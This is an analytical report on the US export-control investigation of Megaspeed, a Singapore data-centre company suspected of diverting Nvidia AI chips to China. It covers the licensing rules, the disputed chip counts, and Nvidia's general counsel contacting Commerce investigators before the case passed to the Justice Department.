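# The US investigation of Megaspeed: Nvidia's contact with investigators and the move to the Justice Department

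## The chip export rules, the agencies that enforce them and the people involved

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres and buys Nvidia's AI chips. In 2024 US Commerce Department agents began investigating whether it had sent those chips on to China, which US law allows only with a licence. On 9 November 2026 Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett reported in the New York Times that the investigation had stopped suddenly late in 2025 and that the case had passed to the Justice Department. The shift came after Nvidia's chief lawyer emailed the agents about the inquiry and named one of their superiors, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). The next morning Regyl Jaen covered the same events in IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe Into Firm* (2026), under a headline ending "After Nvidia Intervened".

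"After" gives only the order of two events, but most readers will infer a cause. IBTimes UK encouraged this with a line under the headline about the lawyer's outreach "prompting the probe's transfer". The Times's unnamed sources said officials moved the case quickly so that nobody could later call the government's investigation compromised. If that is right, the email did lead to the transfer, but because officials worried about what it might do to the case. That is different from Nvidia getting an investigation stopped, which is how a hurried reader might take the headline.

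There are few independent accounts of these events. Stanciuc (2026), in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, summarized the Times report the day it was published and noted that her outlet, The Next Web, had not verified it. The Times attributed the agents' alarm and the motive for the transfer to unnamed current and former officials and other people familiar with the matter. The two departments gave the government's version in a joint statement on 17 November, published by the Department of Justice (2026). They confirmed that Justice now leads a criminal investigation of Megaspeed and said the change came after an inspection in June 2025. They also complained of "inaccurate information" in the press without identifying it, and did not mention the email. The account of the email and its effect therefore rests on the press reports. No charges against Megaspeed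 had become public by early December 2026.

### Why the chips need a licence

Export controls are the US rules that require a licence to send certain goods to certain countries or buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most of them. In October 2022 it began requiring a licence to export advanced AI chips to China. BIS gave a military reason, saying that the chips used to train large AI models can also help a state design weapons, analyse intelligence and run mass surveillance, and that it did not want American technology to speed up that work in China. Nvidia has long disputed the policy. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and argued that they were losing American companies a market and pushing Chinese competitors to build their own chips.

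Since October 2023, BIS has defined the controlled chips mainly by their "total processing performance", which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some slower chips that have high performance for their area of silicon. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800, more than three times the threshold.

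The seller first determines whether an export needs a licence by looking up the product's number on BIS's control list and checking the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If one is required, the seller applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments before deciding. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of application, so sellers can tell in advance how likely approval is. Until 2026, the policy for the strongest AI chips going to China was a presumption of denial, which made the licence requirement a ban in practice.

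In 2024 and 2025, a seller could ship even Nvidia's best chips to a genuinely Singaporean buyer without a licence. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have changed this for most of the world, including Singapore, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that BIS would not enforce it. Two limits on these licence-free sales bear directly on Megaspeed.

US export controls still apply to a chip after it is delivered. Sending it on from Singapore to China counts as a "reexport" and needs the same licence as a direct shipment. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, but the rules also cover foreign-made products that depend on US technology. Sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one declared or permitted is called diversion. Since October 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also needed a licence for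 these chips, wherever it takes delivery. An investigator looking at a Singapore buyer therefore wants to know where the chips physically are and who really controls the company. Paperwork can mislead on both points, so BIS relies on end-use checks, in which officials visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer declared and are being used as declared.

The 2025 rules did not generally stop a Chinese company from paying for computing time on chips that stayed outside China. Export controls apply to the movement of goods and technology, and a customer in Shanghai who logs in to a server in Singapore has not moved the server. BIS warned in May 2025 that a provider might still need a licence if it knew the customer was training AI models for weapons or military intelligence. Otherwise, a data-centre company could have served only Chinese customers without breaking the export rules, provided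 that it was not Chinese-controlled and the hardware was not moved.

A supplier like Nvidia is not automatically responsible for what its customer does later, but it breaks the rules if it sells knowing that a violation will follow. Under the BIS definition, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which investigators may infer from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. The departments' joint statement mentioned Nvidia only as a company that investigators asked for sales records in May 2025 and that put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. That list is Nvidia's own record of customers it will not supply and does not have the force of a government order.

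### What Nvidia may sell to China

The near-ban on powerful chips loosened in December 2025. On 8 December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25 per cent going to the US government. The H200 is from the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's leading chips at the time, which Trump excluded from the offer.

BIS turned the announcement into a rule in January 2026. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the processing scale and whose memory transfers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and a memory speed of about 4,800 gigabytes per second. Blackwell's B200 does not, because it scores around 36,000. The H200 still needs a licence, but applications are now more likely to be approved.

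Under the licence's conditions, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not leave American customers short of chips. Its total shipments of a chip to China, measured in processing performance, may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must show that it screens its own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but the testing requirement means that chips made in Taiwan are first imported into the United States, and in January 2026 Trump placed a 25 per cent tariff on them at that point.

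BIS has rewritten its chip rules at least once a year since 2022, so these January 2026 terms may have changed by the end of the year. Later changes have limited bearing on Megaspeed because the government judges an export by the rules in force on the day it happened. If someone sent Nvidia chips to China without a required licence in 2024, that remains a violation even if BIS would be inclined to approve the same shipment today. A defence lawyer could point out that the government now allows, for a fee, sales it once called too dangerous, but that isn't a legal defence.

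### What each department can do

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the statute behind all this, and it splits the punishments between two departments.

BIS handles the civil side. Its special agents can interview witnesses, demand records, inspect goods and make arrests. For each violation, BIS can impose a fine of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation ($374,474 in 2025), or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The second limit matters more for AI chips, since a single unlawful sale worth $100 million would expose the seller to a penalty of up to $200 million. BIS can also revoke licences and bar a company from dealing in US exports, which may hurt a business that depends on American hardware more than a fine would. It generally does not need to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. In April 2023 it settled a purely civil case against the disk-drive maker Seagate,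 over sales to the Chinese company Huawei, for $300 million.

BIS agents can carry out an entire criminal investigation, but only Justice Department lawyers can take the case to a grand jury and then to trial. They have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The maximum sentence under the Act is 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of $1 million for each violation. Under the general federal sentencing law, a court may impose a larger fine, up to twice what the offender gained. A large company can absorb a fine from either department, but its executives have much more to fear from a prosecutor because they could go to prison.

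The Justice Department does prosecute chip smuggling. In their joint statement, the departments counted seventeen defendants charged in six separate chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and claimed that Commerce's export penalties had risen eighteen-fold from the Biden years. The departments wrote the statement to answer bad press, but the figures suggest that transferring a case to Justice is not in itself a way to quietly drop it. The transfer gives Justice the lead in the case, and BIS keeps its civil powers over the same conduct.

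BIS and other departments can also put a company on the Entity List without a prosecutor. Nobody may send US goods to a party on this public list without a licence. How BIS handled the question of listing Megaspeed became a separate dispute.

### The people

Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, was Megaspeed's chief executive when US agents interviewed her in June 2025. *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*, by Greenwood and Cameron, quotes a company statement that she left on 30 August 2025. According to press reports, US officials believe she worked for Chinese intelligence; China has called the spy claims smears. Singapore is investigating her and Megaspeed over suspected false declarations connected to server purchases, and its government has stressed that its inquiry into her is unrelated to espionage.

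Jensen Huang, who is not related to Alice Huang, co-founded Nvidia and has led it for 33 years, with one short gap. In November 2026 he admitted to a relationship with her. That admission is a large part of why a year-old transfer between two government departments became front-page news. Nvidia announced his resignation on 12 November and made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. Eleven days later the board voted unanimously to bring him back (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Trump, who had called for the reinstatement, said that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang.

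Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel (its chief lawyer), emailed the agents. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that Jensen Huang pointed to Teter as the executive with whom "the buck stops" on export compliance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia’s Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness*.

Jeffrey Kessler, the superior Teter named, is Under Secretary for Industry and Security. Trump nominated him to the post, which puts him in charge of BIS, including the agents on the Megaspeed case. The Times reported that Teter wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact the agents. Some officials thought Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke procedure, while a Commerce official told the paper that Kessler had instructed the agents to follow procedure strictly in the case.

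Kessler reports to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Attorney General Todd Blanche leads the Justice Department, whose prosecutors will decide whether anyone at Megaspeed faces charges.

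## What Megaspeed was suspected of and what Commerce investigators had done by June 2025

Commerce investigators had two main questions: whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and whether it was really Chinese-controlled and so had needed licences to buy them. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the US inquiry covered both, according to Cryptopolitan's summary of the article, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025).

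Press coverage often confuses these suspicions with Megaspeed's practice of renting computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies. Such rentals were generally lawful at the time, provided that Megaspeed was not Chinese-controlled. If it was, all of its chip purchases could have been illegal even if every chip had stayed in Malaysia.

### Who controlled the company

On paper, Megaspeed stopped being Chinese in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company, split off its overseas business in Singapore and renamed it Megaspeed, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). 7Road's owners include China's central government and several local governments. CNN described the business as an inactive gaming subsidiary that became one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips within three years, according to Slashdot's *Did Alice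 Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026). Nvidia gave the new company a sought-after endorsement within four days of its creation, according to a Bloomberg report carried in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

Alice Huang had been executive director of a Shanghai fund that had invested in 7Road, and Megaspeed listed her as its managing director for its first eight months. By October 2025, corporate records listed Megaspeed's owner as a shell company belonging to James Tan, a Singaporean director based in Shanghai. Times reporters who went to the shell company's address found an accounting firm whose staff did not know how to reach him. They found two employees at Megaspeed's office in central Singapore. A human resources manager told the reporters that Tan was never there, that most of the directors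 were based in China and that most of the clients were Chinese.

Speedmatrix, the Malaysian subsidiary Megaspeed set up in early 2024, looked no busier. Its registered address was a run-down storefront with a construction company's sign outside. It also had an office on the upper floors of a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. An administrator who came out of that office for lunch could not say what the company did. A year later, CBS News' *Megaspeed's vacant offices raise questions about ties to Nvidia and China* (2026) linked Megaspeed's unusual footprint to the question of whether it was a front for the Chinese government.

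Empty offices are weak evidence of that. A company that rents out servers needs data centres and engineers, but it can operate with a tiny head office. It matters more that most of the directors were in China, because a prosecutor could argue that a company's headquarters is wherever the people in charge work.

Nvidia's compliance staff examined the ownership and reached the opposite conclusion. A spokesman told the Times that a company based outside China wholly owned and operated Megaspeed, and that it had no Chinese shareholders. Aaron Bartnick, who worked on technology security in the Biden administration, thought the ownership claims and the possible ties to sanctioned companies should have made Nvidia's executives hesitate. Nvidia could be right about the shareholders and Bartnick's concern could still be valid, because a share register would not show whether a shareholder was a nominee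 for someone else. The Times did not report that Tan was a nominee. *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2025) calls Megaspeed a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned company, which is a fair description of 2023 but does not establish who ran the company afterwards.

The theory that Megaspeed was under Chinese control may be the more dangerous of the two for the company, because prosecutors could prove it without tracing any chips to Shanghai.

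### What Megaspeed did for Alibaba

Megaspeed's best-documented Chinese customer is Alibaba, which dealt with it through a Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Because its parent is Chinese, Apex could not take delivery of restricted chips without a licence, but it could pay to use another company's chips. Other Chinese companies made similar arrangements. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia*, ByteDance, the creator of TikTok, arranged to use Nvidia chips in Malaysia on a comparable scale, although the provider, Aolani, was running only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time.

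The Times noted that serving Chinese customers remotely could still be unlawful if a company did it on behalf of a Chinese company, and rules from 2023 aimed to curb shipments of chips that middlemen acquired for Chinese firms. So the legal question about Alibaba is whether Megaspeed bought chips for its own business and rented Alibaba access to them, or bought them on Alibaba's behalf.

Internal Megaspeed records allow a partial test. Reuters reviewed 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 for AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. The approvals repeatedly list Apex as a customer for computing services. Reuters described the largest entries in a companion piece, The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

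Two of these, from March 2025, describe refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which is close to the full price of the hardware. In July 2025 Speedmatrix ordered 249 systems built on Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, for $804 million, or about $3.23 million each. Another $136 million of components for them raised the cost to about $3.78 million each. If Apex paid those deposits, Alibaba put up most of the money for the machines before it used them. That would help explain where a company as obscure as Megaspeed got billions of dollars, a question the Times had left open in 2025.

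The quantities match as well, so Megaspeed seems to have bought hardware to fill Alibaba's orders. One Apex agreement, worth $445 million, covers 2,248 computing modules, and Speedmatrix's purchases include an order for 2,248 servers with H200 chips. A supplementary agreement listed among the Alibaba deals, worth $1.1 billion, adds 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That is exactly 180 petaflops for each of the 249 GB300 systems, which is Nvidia's 16-bit rating for a standard rack of 72 such chips.

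A company that buys servers to fill a customer's order is not necessarily acting as the customer's agent. Cloud companies often expand after signing a big customer, and they like to be paid early. Apex's deposits were refundable and were part of a computing agreement that ran until March 2028, which looks more like reserving capacity than acquiring machines. An investigator would want to know who held title to the servers, who could order them moved and who kept them when the contract ended. The entries Reuters described do not cover these points.

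They also do not identify the end users or show hardware reaching China. Alibaba has said that it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. On this evidence, the Alibaba business looks like very large-scale rental, with some doubt about whether Megaspeed was really the buyer. It is not evidence of smuggling. Washington has since required certain overseas data centres to obtain licences to provide significant computing capacity to Chinese firms.

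### How many chips it bought

Published totals for Megaspeed's purchases run from about $2 billion to more than $13 billion, because they count different things over different periods.

The Times put the figure at nearly $2 billion between June 2024 and June 2025, using Malaysian import records from the trade-data company ImportGenius. Speedmatrix received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology in that time. One of the earliest, in June 2024, contained $25.4 million worth of servers with H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China to stay within the 2022 limits, but BIS restricted it too in late 2023 (Tom's Hardware, *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*).

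Most of the shipments came from Aivres, a server maker in California that belongs to the Chinese company Inspur, according to the corporate-records company WireScreen. The US put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. Legal experts told the Times that Nvidia could still sell freely to Aivres because it is a US company. The chips therefore went from Nvidia through Aivres to the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, a formerly Chinese company. The purchase from Aivres could be lawful, but this kind of supply chain attracts the attention of export-control agents.

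Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported much more, at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from its launch in 2023 to November 2025. The hardware contained 136,000 graphics processors, the type of chip used for AI, and more than half of them were from the Blackwell line. These figures came from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the company Big Trade Data. A year later, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* gave a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion since 2023.

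The later end date and the inclusion of Indonesia explain some of the difference from the Times's figure, but probably not all of it. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed completed most of its processor purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025. The Times reported that it bought about $1 billion worth in the summer of 2024 and roughly another $1 billion worth over the following nine months. A rush as large as Bloomberg described should have pushed the Times's total well above $2 billion, so at least one set of trade records is probably incomplete or wrongly valued.

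The $13.3 billion that Reuters found in the internal records includes deposits, loans, amendments and overlapping transactions, so it is not a total of purchases. The same hardware can be counted once when Megaspeed buys it and again when Apex pays to use it. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went through.

The customs totals set a rough upper limit on how much hardware from Megaspeed's recorded imports could have gone to China. An allegation of $7.5 billion in shipments to China, for example, would exceed Bloomberg's total by more than half, so it would require evidence that Megaspeed obtained chips in some other way.

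### The missing chips

The main argument that Megaspeed diverted chips is that if it imported many more than anyone can find in its data centres, the rest must be somewhere else, and demand was greatest in China.

Bloomberg's figures for Blackwell chips are the strongest evidence that some chips are unaccounted for. More than half of the 136,000 chips, or over 68,000, were Blackwells. Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand of them when they visited Megaspeed's data centres, according to inventory details that Nvidia shared with US officials. Timing may explain some of the difference, because a batch of 17,544 chips arrived in November 2025, possibly after the visits. Excluding that batch still leaves more than 50,000 Blackwells. Even if the staff saw 5,000, over 45,000 are unaccounted for, and these would have cost about $2 billion at the price Megaspeed paid for its GB300s. The research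 institute Epoch AI also reads Bloomberg's reporting as implying a shortfall of tens of thousands of chips.

The customs records might be wrong, as the conflict with the Times's total suggests. Chips that Megaspeed moved from Malaysia to Indonesia could be counted as imports twice. But the internal contracts partly support the customs count. Reuters listed orders for about 6,500 servers with H100 and H200 chips, the generation before Blackwell. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 52,000 chips. The customs data imply somewhat under 68,000 non-Blackwell chips. If those orders went through, the customs data cannot be greatly inflated, at least for the older chips.

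A better innocent explanation is that the chips were in storage. Megaspeed rushed to buy chips in spring 2025, just before a Biden-era permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start, and a buyer that feared being cut off would take delivery before it had anywhere to run them. Running 68,000 Blackwells in 72-chip racks, at roughly 120 kilowatts per rack, takes more than 110 megawatts. Megaspeed was still arranging that much power in mid-2025. Its records contain a May agreement for 96 megawatts in Malaysia and an August proposal for another 100, with delivery in 2026.

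Nvidia gave more or less this explanation. In mid-November 2025 it said its visits had confirmed that the chips its partners shipped to Megaspeed were where they were supposed to be. In December it told Bloomberg that it had also inspected separate warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. But it would not say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centres, and by then it claimed only to have identified "substantially" all of the products.

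That number could have settled the matter, so it is hard to see why Nvidia withheld it if it was favourable, though customer confidentiality is a possible reason. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg later found other problems with Nvidia's checks. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. The count Nvidia gave US officials of the chips its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed was also 50,000 too low. Nvidia declined to comment to Bloomberg on the two operators.

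Leaving chips in storage is also costly, which makes the explanation less convincing. AI chips lose value quickly as new models come out, and a business that rents them out earns nothing while they sit in a warehouse. Most of the Blackwells had been in the region for over six months by December 2025. A company might accept the loss for a few months while it waited for a building, but it would be strange to leave a couple of billion dollars' worth of hardware unused for much longer.

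Megaspeed, or someone it supplied, may have sent the chips to China. Several facts are consistent with this. In a 2024 presentation to investors, written in Mandarin, Megaspeed boasted of a very large cluster of Nvidia chips "in a specific area" that it did not name. Bloomberg found a Chinese company that used the same branding as Megaspeed and was advertising for people to work on restricted Nvidia chips near a Shanghai site. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

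The Shanghai chips are the closest thing to physical evidence, but they are not linked to Megaspeed's imports. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced a GB300 rack at the site to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese hardware maker. The known GB300 order in Megaspeed's records was with Aivres. Shuoyao, the company that pledged the rack as security for a loan, described its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. A standard rack also holds only 72 chips, a tiny fraction of the 45,000-chip gap. The rack suggests that people around Alice Huang could get Blackwells into China, but it does not explain where Megaspeed's went.

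Megaspeed denies all the allegations. In a statement of 23 December 2025, which it was still using when the scandal broke, it called the Bloomberg report misleading, said there was no evidence of violations and raised the possibility of suing (China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). Nvidia went further in November 2026 and said the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year." Bloomberg itself reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China, as Thairath Online noted, and Malaysia's trade ministry said much the same. But Nvidia's claim is too strong, because tens of thousands of chips have no published location and a lack of clear evidence does not disprove the allegations.

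### Chips that arrived after Nvidia's cut-off

Nvidia says it stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, except for parts and replacement components that Commerce allowed, Stanciuc reported. But Malaysian trade records show the 17,544 GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, arriving in November 2025. They arrived within the period covered by Bloomberg's $4.6 billion total, so their value should not be added to it.

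Megaspeed's contracts suggest where these chips came from. In July 2025, Speedmatrix ordered 249 GB300 systems from Aivres for $804 million. If each was a standard 72-chip rack, the order was for 17,928 chips at about $44,850 each. The November imports had about the same price per chip and amounted to 98 per cent of the quantity ordered, so they are very likely the same hardware. If so, Megaspeed placed the order a month after Nvidia says it stopped selling, received most of it four months later, and had promised the capacity to Alibaba by the end of February 2026.

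This is awkward for Nvidia, but it makes diversion of this batch somewhat less likely. Megaspeed had a paying customer waiting for the machines, and the contract required it to supply computing capacity from them rather than hand them over.

Nvidia may have technically complied with its ban. It sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, so Aivres may have used chips it had already bought, and a "no sell" list has little effect if partners do not apply it too. It is also unclear whether the ban covered Megaspeed's affiliates, such as Speedmatrix. But a supplier that wanted to keep its chips away from Megaspeed would have started with Aivres, which the Times found was the source of most of the Malaysian shipments. Nvidia told Reuters in December 2026 that it was completing its checks on Aivres and did not plan to sell to it.

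Nvidia's public statements in late 2025 are also hard to reconcile with a firm ban. In October, its spokesman told the Times that Megaspeed was running "a small commercial cloud" within the rules. Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had not placed new orders for months but did not explain why. In mid-November, it told Bloomberg that it had asked the US government whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and had been told no. Nvidia could still have imposed a ban that the government did not require and kept quiet about it, and the departments' joint statement supports its account of the June date. But Megaspeed remained an official Nvidia Cloud Partner in November 2026, and Stanciuc reported the $787 million of imports under a headline that contrasted them with the ban.

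### From the first warning to the June 2025 check

According to a chronology the Department of Justice published in November 2026, Commerce noticed suspicious activity while monitoring for the diversion of advanced chips and opened an investigation of Megaspeed in 2024. The next event in the chronology is a request to Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Press reports mostly add to this account of the early steps rather than contradict it, but what the chronology implies about the later transfer to the Justice Department is disputed.

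In September 2024, a BIS official visited Megaspeed's data centre at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia because of suspicions about how much the company was buying, and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, according to three people who spoke to The New York Times. Boxed equipment worries inspectors because a smuggler can show it to them, pass the inspection and then ship it elsewhere without dismantling anything. However, a data centre that had started receiving large shipments about three months earlier would also be expected to have equipment in boxes.

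After the visit, the same people said, US officials told Singapore, Malaysia and Nvidia about their concerns. If so, the government had warned Nvidia about eight months before the May 2025 request, and before Megaspeed's biggest round of buying. The warning is relevant to what Nvidia knew at the time of the sales, though Nvidia's position was that Megaspeed had raised no red flags.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that US authorities asked the company for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed*. He did not say which authority made the request. He also described a post-shipment review, which examined whether the hardware had reached the customer and destination named in the sales paperwork.

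In May 2025 BIS asked for much more. It wanted Nvidia's records of both direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The indirect sales were important because most of the chips in the Malaysian records had come through Aivres. A complete answer would have given agents a list to check against what they found on site.

In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents also carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with Singaporean law enforcement officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The joint statement mentions Nvidia's decision first but gives no exact dates, so it is unclear whether Nvidia acted before the check or in response to it.

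The departments did not say what the agents found or give an address, but the presence of Singaporean officers suggests the visit was in Singapore, where the Times found little more than a half-empty office. Agents could have obtained documents and an interview there that would help establish who ran the company and who its customers were. They could not have counted the chips in Megaspeed's known data centres, which were in Malaysia and Indonesia.

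Even at the right building, an end-use check shows only which chips were there that day. Agents can compare serial numbers on the machines with the seller's records. If chips are missing and the company cannot explain why, agents have a strong lead, but they still need shipping records, witnesses or the chips themselves to show that the missing hardware went to China. If every chip is there, it can still be moved soon afterwards. In other cases, US authorities have found smugglers removing processors from servers after an inspection, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has been accused of setting up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits before the chips were moved on.

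A check also depends on the accuracy of the agents' list. Bloomberg's finding that Nvidia's count of partner sales was 50,000 chips too low is serious because, if agents had worked from that count, they could have matched every chip on it without knowing to look for the other 50,000. Stanciuc's account of Bloomberg's report does not say when Nvidia supplied the count, so it may have come after the June check.

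Investigators need contracts, bank records and testimony to establish who controls a company and whether it bought the machines as someone's agent, because inspecting the hardware can't show either. The June interview was a start on answering those questions.

In its December 2025 statement, Megaspeed said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had made on-site checks and reviews over six months, and that these had confirmed there was no evidence of illegal transfers. BIS has not publicly endorsed that account. In October 2025, four months after the agents interviewed Alice Huang, people familiar with the September 2024 inspection told the Times that US officials still suspected some of the chips had gone to China but had no conclusive evidence.

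## What Nvidia's lawyer did, and when contact with investigators becomes improper

In August 2025, about two months after US agents interviewed Alice Huang, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the agents to ask about the case. He had already phoned Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS and the agents' superior. Bloomberg reported the call and the New York Times the emails, both on 9 November 2026. On 2 December, Teter answered questions under oath before the leaders of two House committees. His testimony broadly supports both reports and helps explain why he got in touch, a question the Times had left open.

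### The call to Kessler

Jensen Huang and two senior Nvidia executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed the Singapore government's investigation of her, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Teter heard about the meeting by email and understood that the executives wanted him to "find out what's going on". He spoke to the Megaspeed lawyer and Alice Huang, probably within days. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Just Handed Congress a Roadmap* (Bardella, 2026), a commentary by a former House Oversight Committee adviser, reports that Teter testified that Jensen Huang and two other executives had directed the call with the lawyer.

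Shortly afterwards, Teter spoke to Kessler about what the committee's summary calls Nvidia's "strange issue". Bloomberg reported that the call took place in late summer 2025 and that Teter asked, as Stanciuc recounted, whether BIS had played a part in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. Kessler referred him to the relevant enforcement officials.

The question about an arrest in Singapore was connected to the American case because BIS agents had visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June. Nvidia would have learned from a yes that the two governments were working together on more than one visit, and from a no that Singapore was probably acting on its own evidence. Either answer would have been useful to Alice Huang's lawyers. Kessler's only response in the committee's summary is the referral.

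The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary and picked points that are awkward for Nvidia. The two chairmen went further in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), which says that Nvidia engaged with the US government in response to Alice Huang's request for information about the Singapore case. Teter was more guarded. When lawmakers asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to her, he said that one "must consider the possibility".

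The timing fits the chairmen's reading, since the call to Kessler came straight after conversations with Alice Huang and her company's lawyer. But Nvidia also had its own reason to be curious, because police had detained the chief executive of a customer that had bought billions of dollars' worth of its chips. Any competent general counsel would take an interest in that. Both motives could have played a part. Teter also told the committees that he thought Jensen Huang had withheld information from him, so he may not have known whose interests he was serving.

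### The emails to the agents

Teter wrote to the agents that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to reach out about the case, but they declined to meet him, the Times reported. Teter said enforcement officials told him it would be "highly unusual" to provide information about an ongoing investigation.

The agents then forwarded the emails to Kessler. Within hours he told them to handle the case "strictly by the book", according to the chronology in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). An unnamed Commerce official described this reply to the Times and said that Kessler had not directed the agents to share information with Nvidia.

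Teter seems to have had some basis for using Kessler's name. By his sworn account, Kessler did send him to the enforcement staff. But a referral is weaker than permission, because it leaves the staff free to refuse. An email saying that Kessler had permitted the contact could suggest to them that their boss had approved the conversation. Much depends on Teter's exact words, but the passages of the Times report that other outlets carried paraphrase the email.

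If the Commerce official described Kessler's reply accurately, it is good evidence that Kessler did not order the agents to cooperate with Nvidia. It is much weaker evidence about the earlier telephone call. When Kessler wrote it, he already knew that his agents had Teter's emails and were uneasy about them, and almost any official in that position would write something similar. By the official's account, the reply also didn't address whether Kessler had given the permission, though he had every reason to tell the agents if Teter had misrepresented him.

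He also seems not to have warned them that Nvidia would be in touch. If he had, they would have had less cause for alarm when the email arrived.

### The instructions that followed

Some weeks after the call, someone at Commerce told the investigators to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (YAC News, 2026), which summarizes Bloomberg's report. The investigators also received a separate order not to name Megaspeed in external communications. *Nvidia Intervened in US Government Probe* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the first instruction slightly more narrowly, as a requirement to route requests to Nvidia through Kessler.

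Commerce has not said who gave these orders or on what authority, and Kessler did not respond to reporters' questions about the first one. He may have given that order himself, since it put him in control. It could also have come from someone above him, or from a department lawyer who had seen Teter's emails and wanted Nvidia's approaches to go through a single channel.

That last possibility is the best innocent explanation. A company's lawyer had just approached the agency's leadership and then the agents, and an agency that wants to prevent this will often name one person to handle all contact. Keeping Megaspeed's name out of outside correspondence could also protect the investigation's secrecy. But Kessler was an odd choice for this role, because his conversation with Nvidia had caused the problem. A department trying to insulate the case would have been wiser to choose a career enforcement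 lawyer who had never spoken to Teter.

The damage the orders could do depends on their scope. Nvidia held the records that agents needed to match chips to buyers, so they would have had follow-up questions for it throughout the case. The clearance rule was a nuisance if Kessler approved such questions the same day, but if he delayed them, it let a political appointee block evidence from the most important witness. The order about Megaspeed's name would hardly matter if it covered only the press. It would have crippled the investigation if it covered letters to server makers, landlords and banks, because an investigator cannot ask a supplier about its sales to a customer without naming the customer.

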